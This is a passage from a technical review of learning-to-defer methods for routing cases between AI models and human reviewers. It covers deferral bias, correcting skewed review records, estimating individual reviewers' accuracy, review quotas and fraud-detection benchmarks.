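| Synthetic | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.49 | 4.61 |
| Jena weather | 3.73 | 4.02 |
| Delhi weather | 2.59 | 2.64 |

On the Jena data, the method also had the lowest cost at each of six fees. It consulted an expert 96% of the time at the lowest fee and 0.1% of the time at the highest.

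These experts were simulated sensors and prediction models, not people. The system also learned the true outcome every time, whereas a fraud desk can't learn it for applicants it refuses. The method assumes that consulting an expert doesn't change the answers or the outcome, but people may react to being corrected. For example, an analyst who knows that the bank lowers their risk estimates may start to raise them. Correction seems best suited to numerical estimates with a stable bias and reliable outcomes.

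### When deferral introduces human bias

A desk can also create bias through the cases it chooses to defer. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The researchers also made one type of galaxy scarce in the training data for a galaxy classifier. That type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third.

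They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. In one group's images, half the galaxies were smooth. In the other two groups, the share was 90% and 10%. People were less accurate on the type they saw more often. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the balanced group, 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth galaxies and 79% in the group that saw few.

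Earlier research on airport screening and mammograms had found a different problem, in which people miss targets they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after giving the same answer many times. In the two uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were not experts. Trained reviewers who know what sort of cases reach them might behave differently.

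If the effect does occur at work, a reviewer's accuracy depends on the deferral policy. Suppose reviewers are right 72% of the time on a balanced sample, and the model is right 68% of the time on smooth galaxies. Deferring the smooth galaxies looks like a gain of 4 percentage points. But if the deferred images are then mostly smooth and reviewers' accuracy falls to 62%, deferral loses 6 points. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A review team could also add some ordinary cases, but these would take up reviewers' time.

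Deferral can also replace a model's bias against a group of people with a reviewer's bias against the same group or another. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that deferral may change the fairness of the whole system and that its method does not limit this change. To measure the change, a desk needs to compare the model's and reviewers' decisions on the same deferred cases, separately for each group.

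Suppose a bank receives applications from 1,000 honest older people and 1,000 honest younger people, and defers 100 from each group:

| Wrongful refusals | Older applicants | Younger applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, all cases | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model's decisions on the deferred cases | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Analysts' decisions on the deferred cases | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Whole system after deferral | 65 | 15 | 80 |

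Deferral reduces wrongful refusals from 90 to 80, but the gap between the groups grows from 3 to 5 percentage points. A desk that checked only overall accuracy would count this as an improvement. If it also recorded every refusal as a fraud, its records would show neither the 80 wrongful refusals nor the gap. To detect the gap, the bank would need evidence about refused applicants that didn't come from the analysts who refused them.

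## Learning about reviewers from incomplete records

A bank's records also lack most of the answers its analysts would have given. A deferral system would ideally learn from every analyst's answer to every past case, but a bank that asks one of its ten analysts about each application has only a tenth of those answers. If it sends only 5% of applications to an analyst, it has one in 200. Running the system doesn't supply the missing answers, because each deferral shows only whether the chosen expert was right, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* points out.

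Engineers can predict the missing answers from the recorded ones. How well this works depends on how the desk decided who got which case.

### How past assignments distort the record

Suppose two analysts share eight applications, four easy and four hard. The second and third columns show whether each analyst would have been right, which the bank never sees in full. The last two columns show what the bank would record under two ways of assigning the cases.

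| Application | Analyst A | Analyst B | Record if assigned at random | Record if hard cases go to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | Right | Right | A right | B right |
| 2 (easy) | Right | Right | B right | B right |
| 3 (easy) | Right | Right | B right | B right |
| 4 (easy) | Right | Wrong | A right | B wrong |
| 5 (hard) | Right | Right | A right | A right |
| 6 (hard) | Right | Wrong | B wrong | A right |
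| 7 (hard) | Wrong | Wrong | A wrong | A wrong |
| 8 (hard) | Wrong | Wrong | B wrong | A wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | A 75%, B 50% | A 50%, B 75% |

If cases are assigned at random, the ones an analyst answered resemble the ones they didn't, so the analyst's record is a fair guide to how they would do on the rest. Four cases each would be too few in practice, but luck matters less as the numbers grow. If the hard cases went to A, then A looks worse than B despite being the better analyst. An engineer who filled the gaps from these averages would expect B to be right on three-quarters of the hard cases, when B is right on only a quarter of them.

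The engineer can correct the distortion if each analyst received some cases of both kinds and the bank knows how it assigned them. Suppose there were 100 easy and 100 hard cases, and A received 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. With the same skills as in the table, A's recorded accuracy is 60% and B's is 65%. To correct these figures, the engineer divides the number of correct answers on each kind of case by the analyst's chance of receiving that kind. A's 20 correct answers on easy cases count as 100, and the 40 on hard cases count as 50, for a corrected accuracy of 150 out of 200, or 75%. The same calculation for B gives 50%.

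This method is called *inverse propensity weighting*. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) applies it to a related problem, in which the records come from past decision-makers who favoured some actions over others. The method can't help if A never received an easy case. It also gives misleading results if whoever assigned the cases relied on something the bank didn't record, such as a colleague's warning.

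In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) also worked with records that show only the result of the action taken. In tests with synthetic and real human responses, their system did better than either the algorithm or the people alone, and choosing among several people improved it further. But Leitão and colleagues note that the method still needs a human decision on every training case.

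Leitão and colleagues also argue that real review desks seldom assign cases at random. Fraud analysts see the cases about which the model is least confident, so the bank has no evidence of how they would do on the rest. It therefore can't safely train a better deferral system on those records, and it will have the same problem whenever it needs to update the new system. A desk that makes 500 reviews could use 50 of them for randomly chosen cases, each assigned to a randomly chosen analyst, but it would then have 50 fewer reviews for difficult cases.

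### Predicting the missing answers

Mozannar and Sontag considered the problem in 2020 and tested their method with a simulated expert who had labelled only some of the photographs. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, developed a fuller method with three steps:

1. Train a neural network to classify all the images, using the true answers. The network learns to summarise each image as a list of numbers.
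2. Train an expertise model to predict from the summary whether the expert will be right. It learns from the few images the expert has answered and also from unanswered ones. When it makes a confident prediction about a slightly altered image, it learns to make the same prediction about a heavily altered copy.
3. Fill the gaps. If the expertise model predicts that the expert will be right, use the true answer. Otherwise, pick a wrong answer at random.

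Engineers can then use the completed data with any deferral method. Hemmer and colleagues tested this on photographs in 20 broad categories, each made up of five narrower ones. One simulated expert knew 60 of the 100 narrow categories. The table shows how well three methods predicted when this expert would be right. The score runs from 0 to 100 and resembles F1, but it penalises a method more for predicting that the expert would be right when the expert was wrong than for the opposite error.

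| Answers from the expert | 40 | 120 | 400 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 79.7 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| Summaries, but no learning from unanswered images | 74.5 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 89.2 |
| Unanswered images, but no summaries | 68.8 | 74.9 | 78.6 | 82.7 |

Images without reviewer answers help when few answers are available, but with 5,000 answers the simpler method in the second row is better. With 120 answers, Mozannar and Sontag's deferral method reached 99.0% of the accuracy it had with answers to all 40,000 training images.

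That percentage understates the loss. If complete records gave 90% accuracy and the model alone gave 85%, then 99% of the full accuracy would be 89.1%. The desk would have lost 0.9 of the 5 percentage points that deferral adds, or almost a fifth of the benefit.

Hemmer and colleagues also used a real radiologist's readings of 2,350 chest X-rays for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs). With 12 answers, the same deferral method reached 99.1% of its full accuracy. However, the expertise model scored about the same with 12 answers (92.6) as with 500 (92.0). An expertise model can score highly by nearly always predicting that an accurate reviewer will be right, so these results are weak evidence that 12 answers are enough to learn where a radiologist goes wrong.

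Compared with complete human answers, the completed records also increased the differences in accuracy between patients' age groups under all three deferral methods tested, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. Differences between men and women fell under two of the three. Hemmer and colleagues found no systematic increase in bias, but a hospital should probably still check the results by age.

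The third step is also flawed, because it turns a probability into a yes or no. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time on every case, a perfect expertise model will always predict "right", and the artificial answers will all be correct. An AI that is right 85% of the time would then defer cases it should keep. Making each artificial answer correct with 75% probability would avoid this.

*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) assumes that reviewers have information the model lacks, and concludes that engineers usually can't simulate their answers accurately. The comparative rule doesn't need those answers, but engineers still have to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right from a fair sample of cases. Hemmer and colleagues randomly chose which images had reviewer answers, with equal numbers from each category, so their tests don't cover records from a desk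 that sent its hard cases to its best analyst.

### Treating missing answers as hidden variables

If the predicted answers are wrong, a deferral system that treats them as real will learn from the mistakes. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, instead keep each missing answer uncertain and train everything together. They use *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for data with hidden values, which alternates between two steps:

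1. **Expectation.** Use the current models to estimate the probability of each possible missing answer, and how much credit each decision-maker deserves for getting the case right.
2. **Maximisation.** Retrain the classifier, the rejector and a separate model of each reviewer to fit those estimates.

Suppose the rejector gives a case a 50% chance of staying with the model, a 30% chance of going to analyst A and a 20% chance of going to analyst B. The model gives the true category a probability of 0.4. A answered correctly. B's answer is missing, but B's model gives the true category a probability of 0.6. In a simplified version of the calculation, the credits are proportional to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the model, 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B. Dividing each by their total gives about 32% for the model, 48% for A and 19% for B. Retraining moves the rejector towards these shares,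 so A will get more cases like this one.

The estimate of a missing answer also shifts towards the true answer, and shifts further for a reviewer who already gets much of the credit. A favourable early estimate of a reviewer could therefore reinforce itself.

Nguyen and colleagues add workload control between the two steps. The engineer sets a minimum and maximum average share of cases for each decision-maker, and the method finds the credits closest to the original ones that respect these limits. It multiplies a decision-maker's credit by the same factor on every case and then rescales the credits. If A has 90% of the credit on one case and 60% on another, and B has the rest, limiting A to an average of 50% changes A's credits to 71% and 29%. A keeps most of the credit on the first case, where A's advantage is larger. The limits apply to average shares during training, so they don't guarantee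 that an analyst will stay within a quota on a particular day.

To test the method, Nguyen and colleagues deleted a random share of each reviewer's answers from four datasets. The table covers three of them:

- **Photographs.** Two simulated experts are each always right on 10 of 20 categories and wrong half the time on the others.
- **Colon tissue.** Two real pathologists classified the images.
- **Mouse bone.** Eight real annotators classified microscope images.

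Each figure is 100 times the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases the model keeps. This is roughly the average accuracy over all deferral rates. "Skip gaps" means learning only from recorded answers, and "predict first" is the better of two methods based on Hemmer and colleagues' approach.

| Data | Answers deleted | Skip gaps | Predict first | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
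| Photographs (simulated) | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| Photographs (simulated) | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Colon tissue (real) | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Colon tissue (real) | 70% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone (real) | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Mouse bone (real) | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

Expectation-maximisation did best in every row. Predicting the missing answers first did worse on the photographs than leaving them out. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these simulated experts often answer similar images differently, which violates the assumption used to predict their answers. Hemmer and colleagues' own simulated expert was consistently right about the narrow categories it knew, so its record was much easier to complete.

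When no answers are missing, all the methods are identical and score 75.4 on photographs, 89.5 on colon tissue and 79.6 on mouse bone. With the simulated experts, performance falls as the records shrink. But with the real reviewers, expectation-maximisation did better with 30% of the answers missing than with none, so part of its lead must come from something other than recovering the missing answers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the odd pattern on mouse bone to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. For both sets of real reviewers, the reference answers are majority votes that include the reviewers' own answers, which makes the reviewers look more accurate.

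Balancing the workload did little harm to accuracy. With half the answers missing and the model handling about half the cases, workload limits changed the two pathologists' shares from 31% and 15% to 25% and 20%, and accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.7%. When the team included a third pathologist who matched the reference answer 99% of the time, balancing reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. On mouse bone, balancing improved the results, apparently because the unbalanced system relied too much on whoever had done best in training.

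The method needs a separate model for each reviewer, which takes a lot of computation for large teams. With eight annotators, training took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours when gaps in the records were skipped. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar reviewers, or using one model that takes a description of the reviewer as an input.

### One pooled model or one for each reviewer

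A pooled model treats all the recorded answers as if they came from one average reviewer, which can hide the differences that make deferral useful. Suppose analyst A is right on 95% of business accounts and 65% of personal ones, analyst B has the opposite strengths, and the AI is right 80% of the time on both. A pooled model would estimate the reviewers' accuracy at 80% on both kinds of account, so deferral would appear to offer no gain. With a separate model of each analyst, the desk could send each account to the analyst who is better at that kind and reach 95% accuracy.

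Fitting a separate model for each analyst requires enough answers from each one. If an analyst is right about 80% of the time, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points. If analysts' true accuracies typically differ from the team average by only 5 points, that average is a better guide to an analyst's accuracy than the analyst's own ten answers. The analyst's own record becomes the better guide after about 64 answers, and estimating accuracy separately for each type of case would require about that many answers per type.

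A desk can also combine an analyst's own record with the team average by adding 64 hypothetical answers scored at that average. If the team average is 80%, the estimate for an analyst who got six of ten right is (6 + 0.8 × 64) / 74, or about 77%. The team average matters less as the analyst's own record grows.

Without pooling, an expert's short record can have too much influence. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) keeps a separate count for each expert. When the model can't decide between several categories, the system looks up each expert's accuracy on past cases involving only those categories and chooses the expert with the highest accuracy. An expert with no such cases scores zero, so a new specialist would lose to anyone with a single correct answer. An expert with one correct answer out of one would also beat a colleague with 95 out of 100. Adding 64 answers at the team average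 to each record would make their estimates about 80% and 89%.

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) showed the harm from pooling in a simulation with three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. On one group of cases, the model could only guess between two categories. The pooled system deferred the same cases whichever expert was available, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best. In tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, also with simulated experts, the disadvantage of pooling shrank as the experts became more alike.

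### Learning from a population of reviewers

Tailor and colleagues instead use a single rejector that receives both the case and a short record of the available reviewer's past decisions. It is trained on records from many reviewers, so it learns how such records relate to accuracy. A new radiologist could read a few old scans before a shift, and the system would adapt without retraining. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one.

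When the system in the test had no record of an analyst, it handled nearly 99% of cases itself, so a new analyst would get almost no work without practice cases.

This method still needs many human answers for its original training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* reduces that need by combining the method with Hemmer and colleagues' approach. A single expertise model, shared across the team, uses a few of each expert's answers to predict which other cases that expert will get right, and these predictions fill in the missing training data. The population rejector then learns from the completed data.

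The test used ten simulated experts, each of whom was always right about eight of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and always wrong about the other two. The researchers evaluated the system on five of these experts and five new ones, using 50 past decisions to describe each. They deliberately chose a weak classifier, which alone was right 76.3% of the time. With 100 training answers per expert, the population system reached 89.1%, compared with 85.8% for a pooled model. On traffic signs, with 86 answers per expert, the figures were 92.9% and 90.2%.

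The next table shows how many percentage points each system gained or lost compared with the CIFAR-10 classifier alone.

| Categories each expert knows | Pooled | Pooled, then adjusted to each expert | Population | Population, weighting similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 of 10 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| 8 of 10 | +9.3 | +9.4 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

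A system could match the classifier's accuracy by never deferring, so the losses come from poor training. Knowing which experts were available mattered most when the experts knew half the categories, because the pooled system then lost accuracy while the population system improved.

These simulated experts are unusually easy to learn about because each is always right or always wrong within a category, so one answer per category shows which categories they get right. Real reviewers differ by degree, and five answers barely distinguish a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on a category from one who is right 80% of the time. The first will get all five cases right 59% of the time, and the second 33% of the time. The paper acknowledges that a few inconsistent answers in the initial records can do disproportionate harm, and that Nguyen and colleagues' method handles noise better but needs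 more data.

A new reviewer may also be unlike anyone in the training population. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* finds that population methods can perform poorly with such reviewers because they learn shortcuts tied to particular categories. Its rejector instead receives the reviewer's estimated skill on the category the model ranks first, but not the category's identity. In tests on medical images and on everyday photographs with real human annotators, this approach improved results with unfamiliar reviewers and needed fewer human answers than other methods.

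## Sharing cases out under fixed review quotas

The comparative rule sends each case to whoever is most likely to be right, however many cases that person already has. If one analyst is better than the model and every colleague on all applications, the rule sends that analyst everything, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* points out. Even in less extreme teams, a few experts are often the preferred choice for most cases, according to *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026). Overloading them can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

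### Capacity by batch and by reviewer

A desk has to set capacity for each person and each period. DeCCaF, the deferral system from the cost-sensitive study, divides cases into batches, such as one day's applications. It then uses a table of quotas, in which H(b, j) is the number of cases that reviewer *j* can handle in batch *b*:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 40 | 0 (day off) |
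| Tuesday | 50 | 0 (training course) | 60 |

Alves and colleagues supply capacity limits of this kind with FiFAR. A monthly limit would not cap the number of cases an analyst receives each day. An analyst with a limit of 1,000 cases over 20 working days would average at most 50 a day, but the system could still send 200 in one day.

### Why assigning cases in order can fail

Suppose two applications have arrived, and analysts A and B have time for one each.

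| | Analyst A's chance of being right | Analyst B's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Application 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A desk that takes the applications in order gives the first to A, who then has no time left, and the second to B. The expected number of correct answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If the desk considers both applications together, it can give the first to B and the second to A, which raises the expected number to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

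Assigning in order is *greedy*, because it makes the best choice available at each step without considering later ones. *Global* assignment compares whole allocations. The greedy method would also have reached 1.80 if application 2 had arrived first, so its result depends partly on the order of arrival. Starting with the most promising match doesn't help here, because that match is A with application 1.

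A is the better analyst on both applications, but A's lead over B is only 0.05 on the first, compared with 0.30 on the second. A's one slot should go to the second application, where the lead is larger.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this. If each decision-maker *a* must receive a fixed share of the cases in the long run, the best policy gives each case *x* to whoever has the highest score

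μ_a(x) − λ_a

where μ_a(x) is that decision-maker's chance of being right and λ_a is a price that stays the same for every case. Economists call this a *shadow price*. Nobody pays it, but it measures how much the desk would gain from a little more of that person's time. In the example, any price for A between 0.05 and 0.30 works if B's price is zero. At 0.10, A's scores fall to 0.85 and 0.80, so application 1 goes to B and application 2 to A.

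The score adjustments add up to the same total for every allocation that meets the quotas, so they can't change which of those allocations is best. Choosing the highest adjusted score for each case gives the highest total, so if those choices also meet the quotas, no other allocation that meets them can produce more correct answers.

### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

DeCCaF needs two trained models before it can assign anything:

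- **The classifier** learns from past applications and their true outcomes. It estimates the probability of fraud, which is also the chance that an automatic refusal would be right.
- **The expertise model** learns from past reviews. Each training example consists of an application, the identity of the analyst who reviewed it and whether that analyst was right. If the analysts see a model's score, the expertise model can use it too.

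One human answer per application is enough because a single expertise model covers the whole team. The model can learn from everyone's answers which applications are hard, and use the analyst's identity to adjust its estimate for each person.

For each application in a new batch, DeCCaF estimates the chance of being right for every option: accepting automatically, refusing automatically or sending the case to a particular analyst. With nine analysts, that makes eleven options. Write P(i, k) for the estimated chance of being right if application *i* gets option *k*, and let A(i, k) equal 1 if the desk chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. The program then looks for the allocation that

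maximises the sum of P(i, k) × A(i, k) over all applications and options

subject to two rules:

- each application gets exactly one option
- each analyst *j* gets exactly H(b, j) applications

(The published formula has "arg min", which would select the worst allocation, but the text requires a maximum.)

The second rule fills every analyst's quota even if the model would do better on some of those cases. Engineers can avoid this by replacing "exactly" with "at most" in the rule. If the model had a 0.97 chance of being right on application 1 in the earlier example, the desk could then leave B free and expect 0.97 + 0.90 = 1.87 correct answers instead of 1.80.

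### Where the error costs enter

To account for some errors being more costly than others, DeCCaF multiplies each past application's training loss by the cost of getting that application wrong. In its main setting, this weight is 1 for a fraud and 0.057 for an honest application. Both models then learn as if frauds were about 17.5 times as common, relative to honest applications, as they really are. An application with a 5.4% chance of fraud gets a weighted probability of about 50%, so the usual cut-off of 0.50 matches the threshold implied by the costs.

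With accurate estimates, this leads to the cheapest choice for any single application, but not necessarily for a batch. A weighted probability measures what fraction of the cost at stake a decision is expected to avoid, and the amount at stake differs between applications. If *p* is the chance of fraud, the amount is p + 0.057 × (1 − p), measured in missed frauds. Suppose an analyst has one slot left and could take either of these:

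| | Chance of fraud | Cost at stake | Analyst's gain in weighted probability over the model | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application 3 | 2% | 0.076 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Application 4 | 20% | 0.246 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

DeCCaF's published algorithm uses the costs only in training and then adds up the weighted probabilities, so it would give the slot to application 3, even though application 4 would save more. Multiplying each application's probabilities by its cost at stake before the assignment would correct this, and the classifier already provides the information needed.

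### Solving time and batch size

The number of possible allocations grows very quickly with the number of cases. There are about 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 cases equally between two analysts. DeCCaF uses CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver from Google that runs several search strategies in parallel. It finds workable allocations fairly quickly but can take extremely long to prove that one is the best, so DeCCaF's designers recommend a time limit. On their machine, allowing more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement, and a one-minute wait hardly matters when cases are assigned once a day.

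When the two rules above are the only ones, a desk doesn't need such a general solver. The problem is then mathematically the same as shipping goods from warehouses with limited stock, which standard algorithms solve exactly and efficiently. Wu and colleagues use one of these algorithms, min-cost max-flow, to assign their batches.

Waiting for a batch to fill delays decisions. Wu and colleagues measured the possible benefits of batching on bank marketing records, with two prediction models as the decision-makers. Batches of 100 gave modest but consistent improvements over assigning cases one at a time. When the two models shared the work equally, medium-sized batches produced the fewest errors. Small batches made it harder to divide the cases well, while large ones delayed learning, because the system saw the outcomes only after each batch.

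This is better evidence for global assignment than DeCCaF's comparison with a greedy method, which gives a case to the next-best analyst when the first choice has no capacity left. The greedy method also used a separate expertise model for each analyst, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the assignment.

### A fixed price for each deferral

Many deferral methods have no quotas and instead apply a fixed penalty for using an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, for example, balances experts' accuracy against their cost. Suppose a team can review 50 applications a day, and an application is deferred when an analyst's lead over the model exceeds a penalty of 0.10. If 40 applications meet that condition on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, the team has ten unused slots on Monday and 30 cases too many on Tuesday.

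A small change in price can also greatly change how many cases are deferred. If the analyst's lead is close to 0.10 on nearly every case, a price of 0.09 defers almost everything and a price of 0.11 almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar jumps when they tried to make a model keep 20% of a set of photographs by adjusting a penalty. The model kept none of them at a penalty weight of 1 and all of them at a weight of 50. They repeatedly narrowed the range between those weights but didn't find a value that worked. They add that radiologists tend to earn similar salaries, so pay provides little basis for setting a different price for each one.

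Wu and colleagues prove that suitable score adjustments exist, but a desk still has to find them and keep them up to date. Their system does this with a running tally for each decision-maker, which rises when that person or model gets more than the target share of cases and falls towards zero when they get less. The system calculates each decision-maker's score by subtracting half the tally from their estimated chance of being right. For someone with a target of 30%, receiving one case adds 0.7 to the tally and lowers the score by 0.35. Each case that goes to somebody else then raises the score by up to 0.15.

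These are large steps compared with most differences in skill. They keep the shares close to their targets but sometimes send a case to the wrong person. In a test on images of possible tumours, subtracting a smaller fraction of the tally reduced errors but let the shares move further from their targets in the short term.

One of the tests used a real person's answers. The person and an image classifier shared 2,000 tasks, consisting of 200 distorted photographs repeated ten times each. To decide who got each task, the system was given only the photograph's level of distortion. Depending on the quotas and the learning method, the error rate was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points lower than with random assignment under the same quotas. The system also received immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which a fraud desk usually can't get.

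### Coverage limits imposed in training

Engineers can also train the system to keep a chosen share of cases for the model. This share is called *coverage*. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, use a rejector that can choose the model alone, one expert alone, or a combination of the model's answer and one expert's. With three experts, it has seven options. During training, they add a penalty to the loss:

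β × max(0, ε − c)²

Here ε is the target coverage and *c* is the average probability that the rejector gives to the model alone. If the target is 0.60 and the average is 0.45, the penalty is 0.0225 × β, and it falls to zero once the average reaches 0.60. The weight β grows during training, so falling short of the target is penalized more and more heavily. The penalty sets only a minimum because, when experts are more accurate than the model, a rejector trained without it would assign almost no cases to the model.

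The usual alternative is to train without a target, rank all the test cases by their deferral scores and defer from the top until the quota is full. Zhang and colleagues object that a system can't do this if it must decide each case as it arrives. That objection doesn't apply to a desk that works in batches, because it has all the day's cases before it assigns any. Zhang and colleagues also found that training the same method for 20% and for 60% coverage produced quite different results under this ranking, so researchers could report whichever looked better.

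Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared their method with five others in an earlier version of the paper. The table's score, also used in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

| Data | Experts | Coverage-constrained method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 20 broad categories | 3 simulated | 88.88 | 81.17 |
| Skin lesions | 2 simulated | 91.49 | 90.15 |
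| Galaxies | 2 simulated | 93.57 | 92.67 |
| Colon tissue | 2 real | 84.79 | 83.02 |
| Colon tissue | 3 real | 88.91 | 87.93 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 real | 91.53 | 90.14 |
| Mouse bone | 8 real | 85.27 | 82.47 |

The lead is by far the largest on the photographs, where each simulated expert was always right on six or seven categories and wrong half the time on the rest. With real experts, the lead is between 1.0 and 2.8 points.

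These leads are weak evidence about the coverage penalty itself, because the researchers added the same penalty to all the other methods. Part of the advantage came from combining answers. Without that option, the score fell by 1.2 points on both the galaxies and the mouse bone images.

The penalty also acts on an average probability, while the system assigns each case to the option with the highest probability. If the rejector gave the model 40% and two experts 30% each on every case, the model's average would be 40%, but the model would decide every case.

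The main limitation for a desk with quotas is that coverage controls only the total number of cases that involve people. On the colon tissue images, the method did well partly by picking out a pathologist who was right 99% of the time, and nothing in the penalty stops it from sending that pathologist too many cases. Nguyen and colleagues' training limits apply to each person, but only on average.

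### When staff are away

DeCCaF takes its quotas as input when it assigns a batch, so an absent analyst gets a quota of zero. If an analyst leaves at midday, the team can rerun the assignment for the remaining cases. Neither change requires retraining. With a deferral penalty or coverage target fixed in training, engineers would have to override it or retrain the system.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* presents a system that keeps learning while the pool of available experts changes. A desk with quotas must also know how many cases each available person can take. Even that may not be enough when work arrives unevenly during the day, since the cost of a deferral then depends on how busy the reviewers are at that moment, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*

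The model can take the cases that absent staff would have reviewed, provided that it has no quota of its own. Wu and colleagues tested this with two decision-makers that had quotas and a third that had none and was wrong 30% of the time. The third had a penalty of zero, so it received a case whenever the others' penalties outweighed their advantage. The system made fewer errors than the third decision-maker did alone. However, Wu and colleagues' mathematical guarantee that the shares stay close to their targets doesn't cover this arrangement.

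### Giving the best reviewer the hardest cases

Global assignment often sends hard cases to the best analyst, who can then look worse than a less able colleague. Suppose a desk has 100 easy and 100 hard cases, and each of two analysts can review 100. The better analyst may get all the hard cases and make more mistakes than the colleague who gets the easy ones.

| | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
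|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 80% |
| Analyst B | 94% | 60% |

The best allocation gives all the hard cases to A and yields 174 correct answers on average, compared with 164.5 if both analysts receive the same mix. But A's measured accuracy is then 80% and B's is 94%.

DeCCaF's designers warn that this could harm analysts' careers, because employers routinely evaluate their performance. They suggest occasionally giving each analyst randomly selected cases and judging everyone on those, though a fair comparison needs many such cases.

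The workload may also be unfair. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when pay is fixed, the most accurate radiologists get more work for the same money. The equal quotas lowered the accuracy of their team of three pathologists by about one percentage point, but also reduced the most accurate pathologist's share of cases from 46% to 26%. That seems a reasonable trade-off, especially as the test did not account for the fatigue that the heavier load might cause.

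Reviewers with equal quotas can still have unequal workloads, because 100 hard cases probably take longer than 100 easy ones. A desk could instead set quotas in minutes of work, using an estimate of how long each case will take. The standard shipping algorithms don't guarantee the best allocation when cases take different amounts of time, so a general solver such as CP-SAT would then be more useful.

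## What the fraud-review benchmarks found

The FiFAR and DeCCaF results seem to conflict on whether a desk gains by modelling its individual analysts. In FiFAR's mixed pool, assigning the deferred cases at random beat two methods that predicted each analyst's errors. DeCCaF, which also predicts each analyst's errors, clearly beat random assignment in five of its six scenarios. Mostly the same researchers ran both studies on the same data, but the tasks were very different.

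### The shared data

Both studies use a public collection of one million applications to open a bank account, which a program generated from anonymised real applications. About 1.1% are fraudulent. The applications cover eight months, which the researchers split chronologically. They train the fraud model on months 1 to 3 and set its cut-off using month 4. They then train the deferral system on simulated past reviews of applications from months 4 to 7, and test on month 8.

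Splitting the data by month makes the test harder because fraud changes over time. The cut-off that caught 57.9% of frauds in month 4 caught 52.1% over months 4 to 8. But the record of past reviews is easier to learn from than a real one, because each application went to one randomly chosen analyst. Neither study therefore tests the distortion that arises when a fraud team sends its hard cases to particular analysts.

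Both studies measure errors in missed frauds, and DeCCaF's central cost ratio is close to FiFAR's.

### FiFAR: who should get each deferred case

Alves and colleagues built their 300 scenarios by varying the type of analyst, the batch size, the deferral rate, the share of analysts absent and how evenly quotas were split among analysts. They made several random draws for each combination.

They compared three deferral methods. Each one automatically refuses the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sends the next 20% or 50% to analysts, and accepts the rest. The methods differ only in who gets each deferred case:

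- **Rejection learning** shares the cases out at random.
- **The greedy method** gives each case in turn to the available analyst with the lowest predicted cost.
- **The optimised method** minimises the predicted cost of the whole batch.

The last two use the same expertise model, which estimates each analyst's chance of a wrongful refusal or a missed fraud on each application.

With a mixed pool, batches of 250, a 20% deferral rate and nobody absent, rejection learning had a loss of 753, compared with 780 for each of the other two methods and 918 for the model alone. Rejection learning had the lowest average loss in all 16 combinations tested with the mixed pool, although in the closest one (759 against 765) the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

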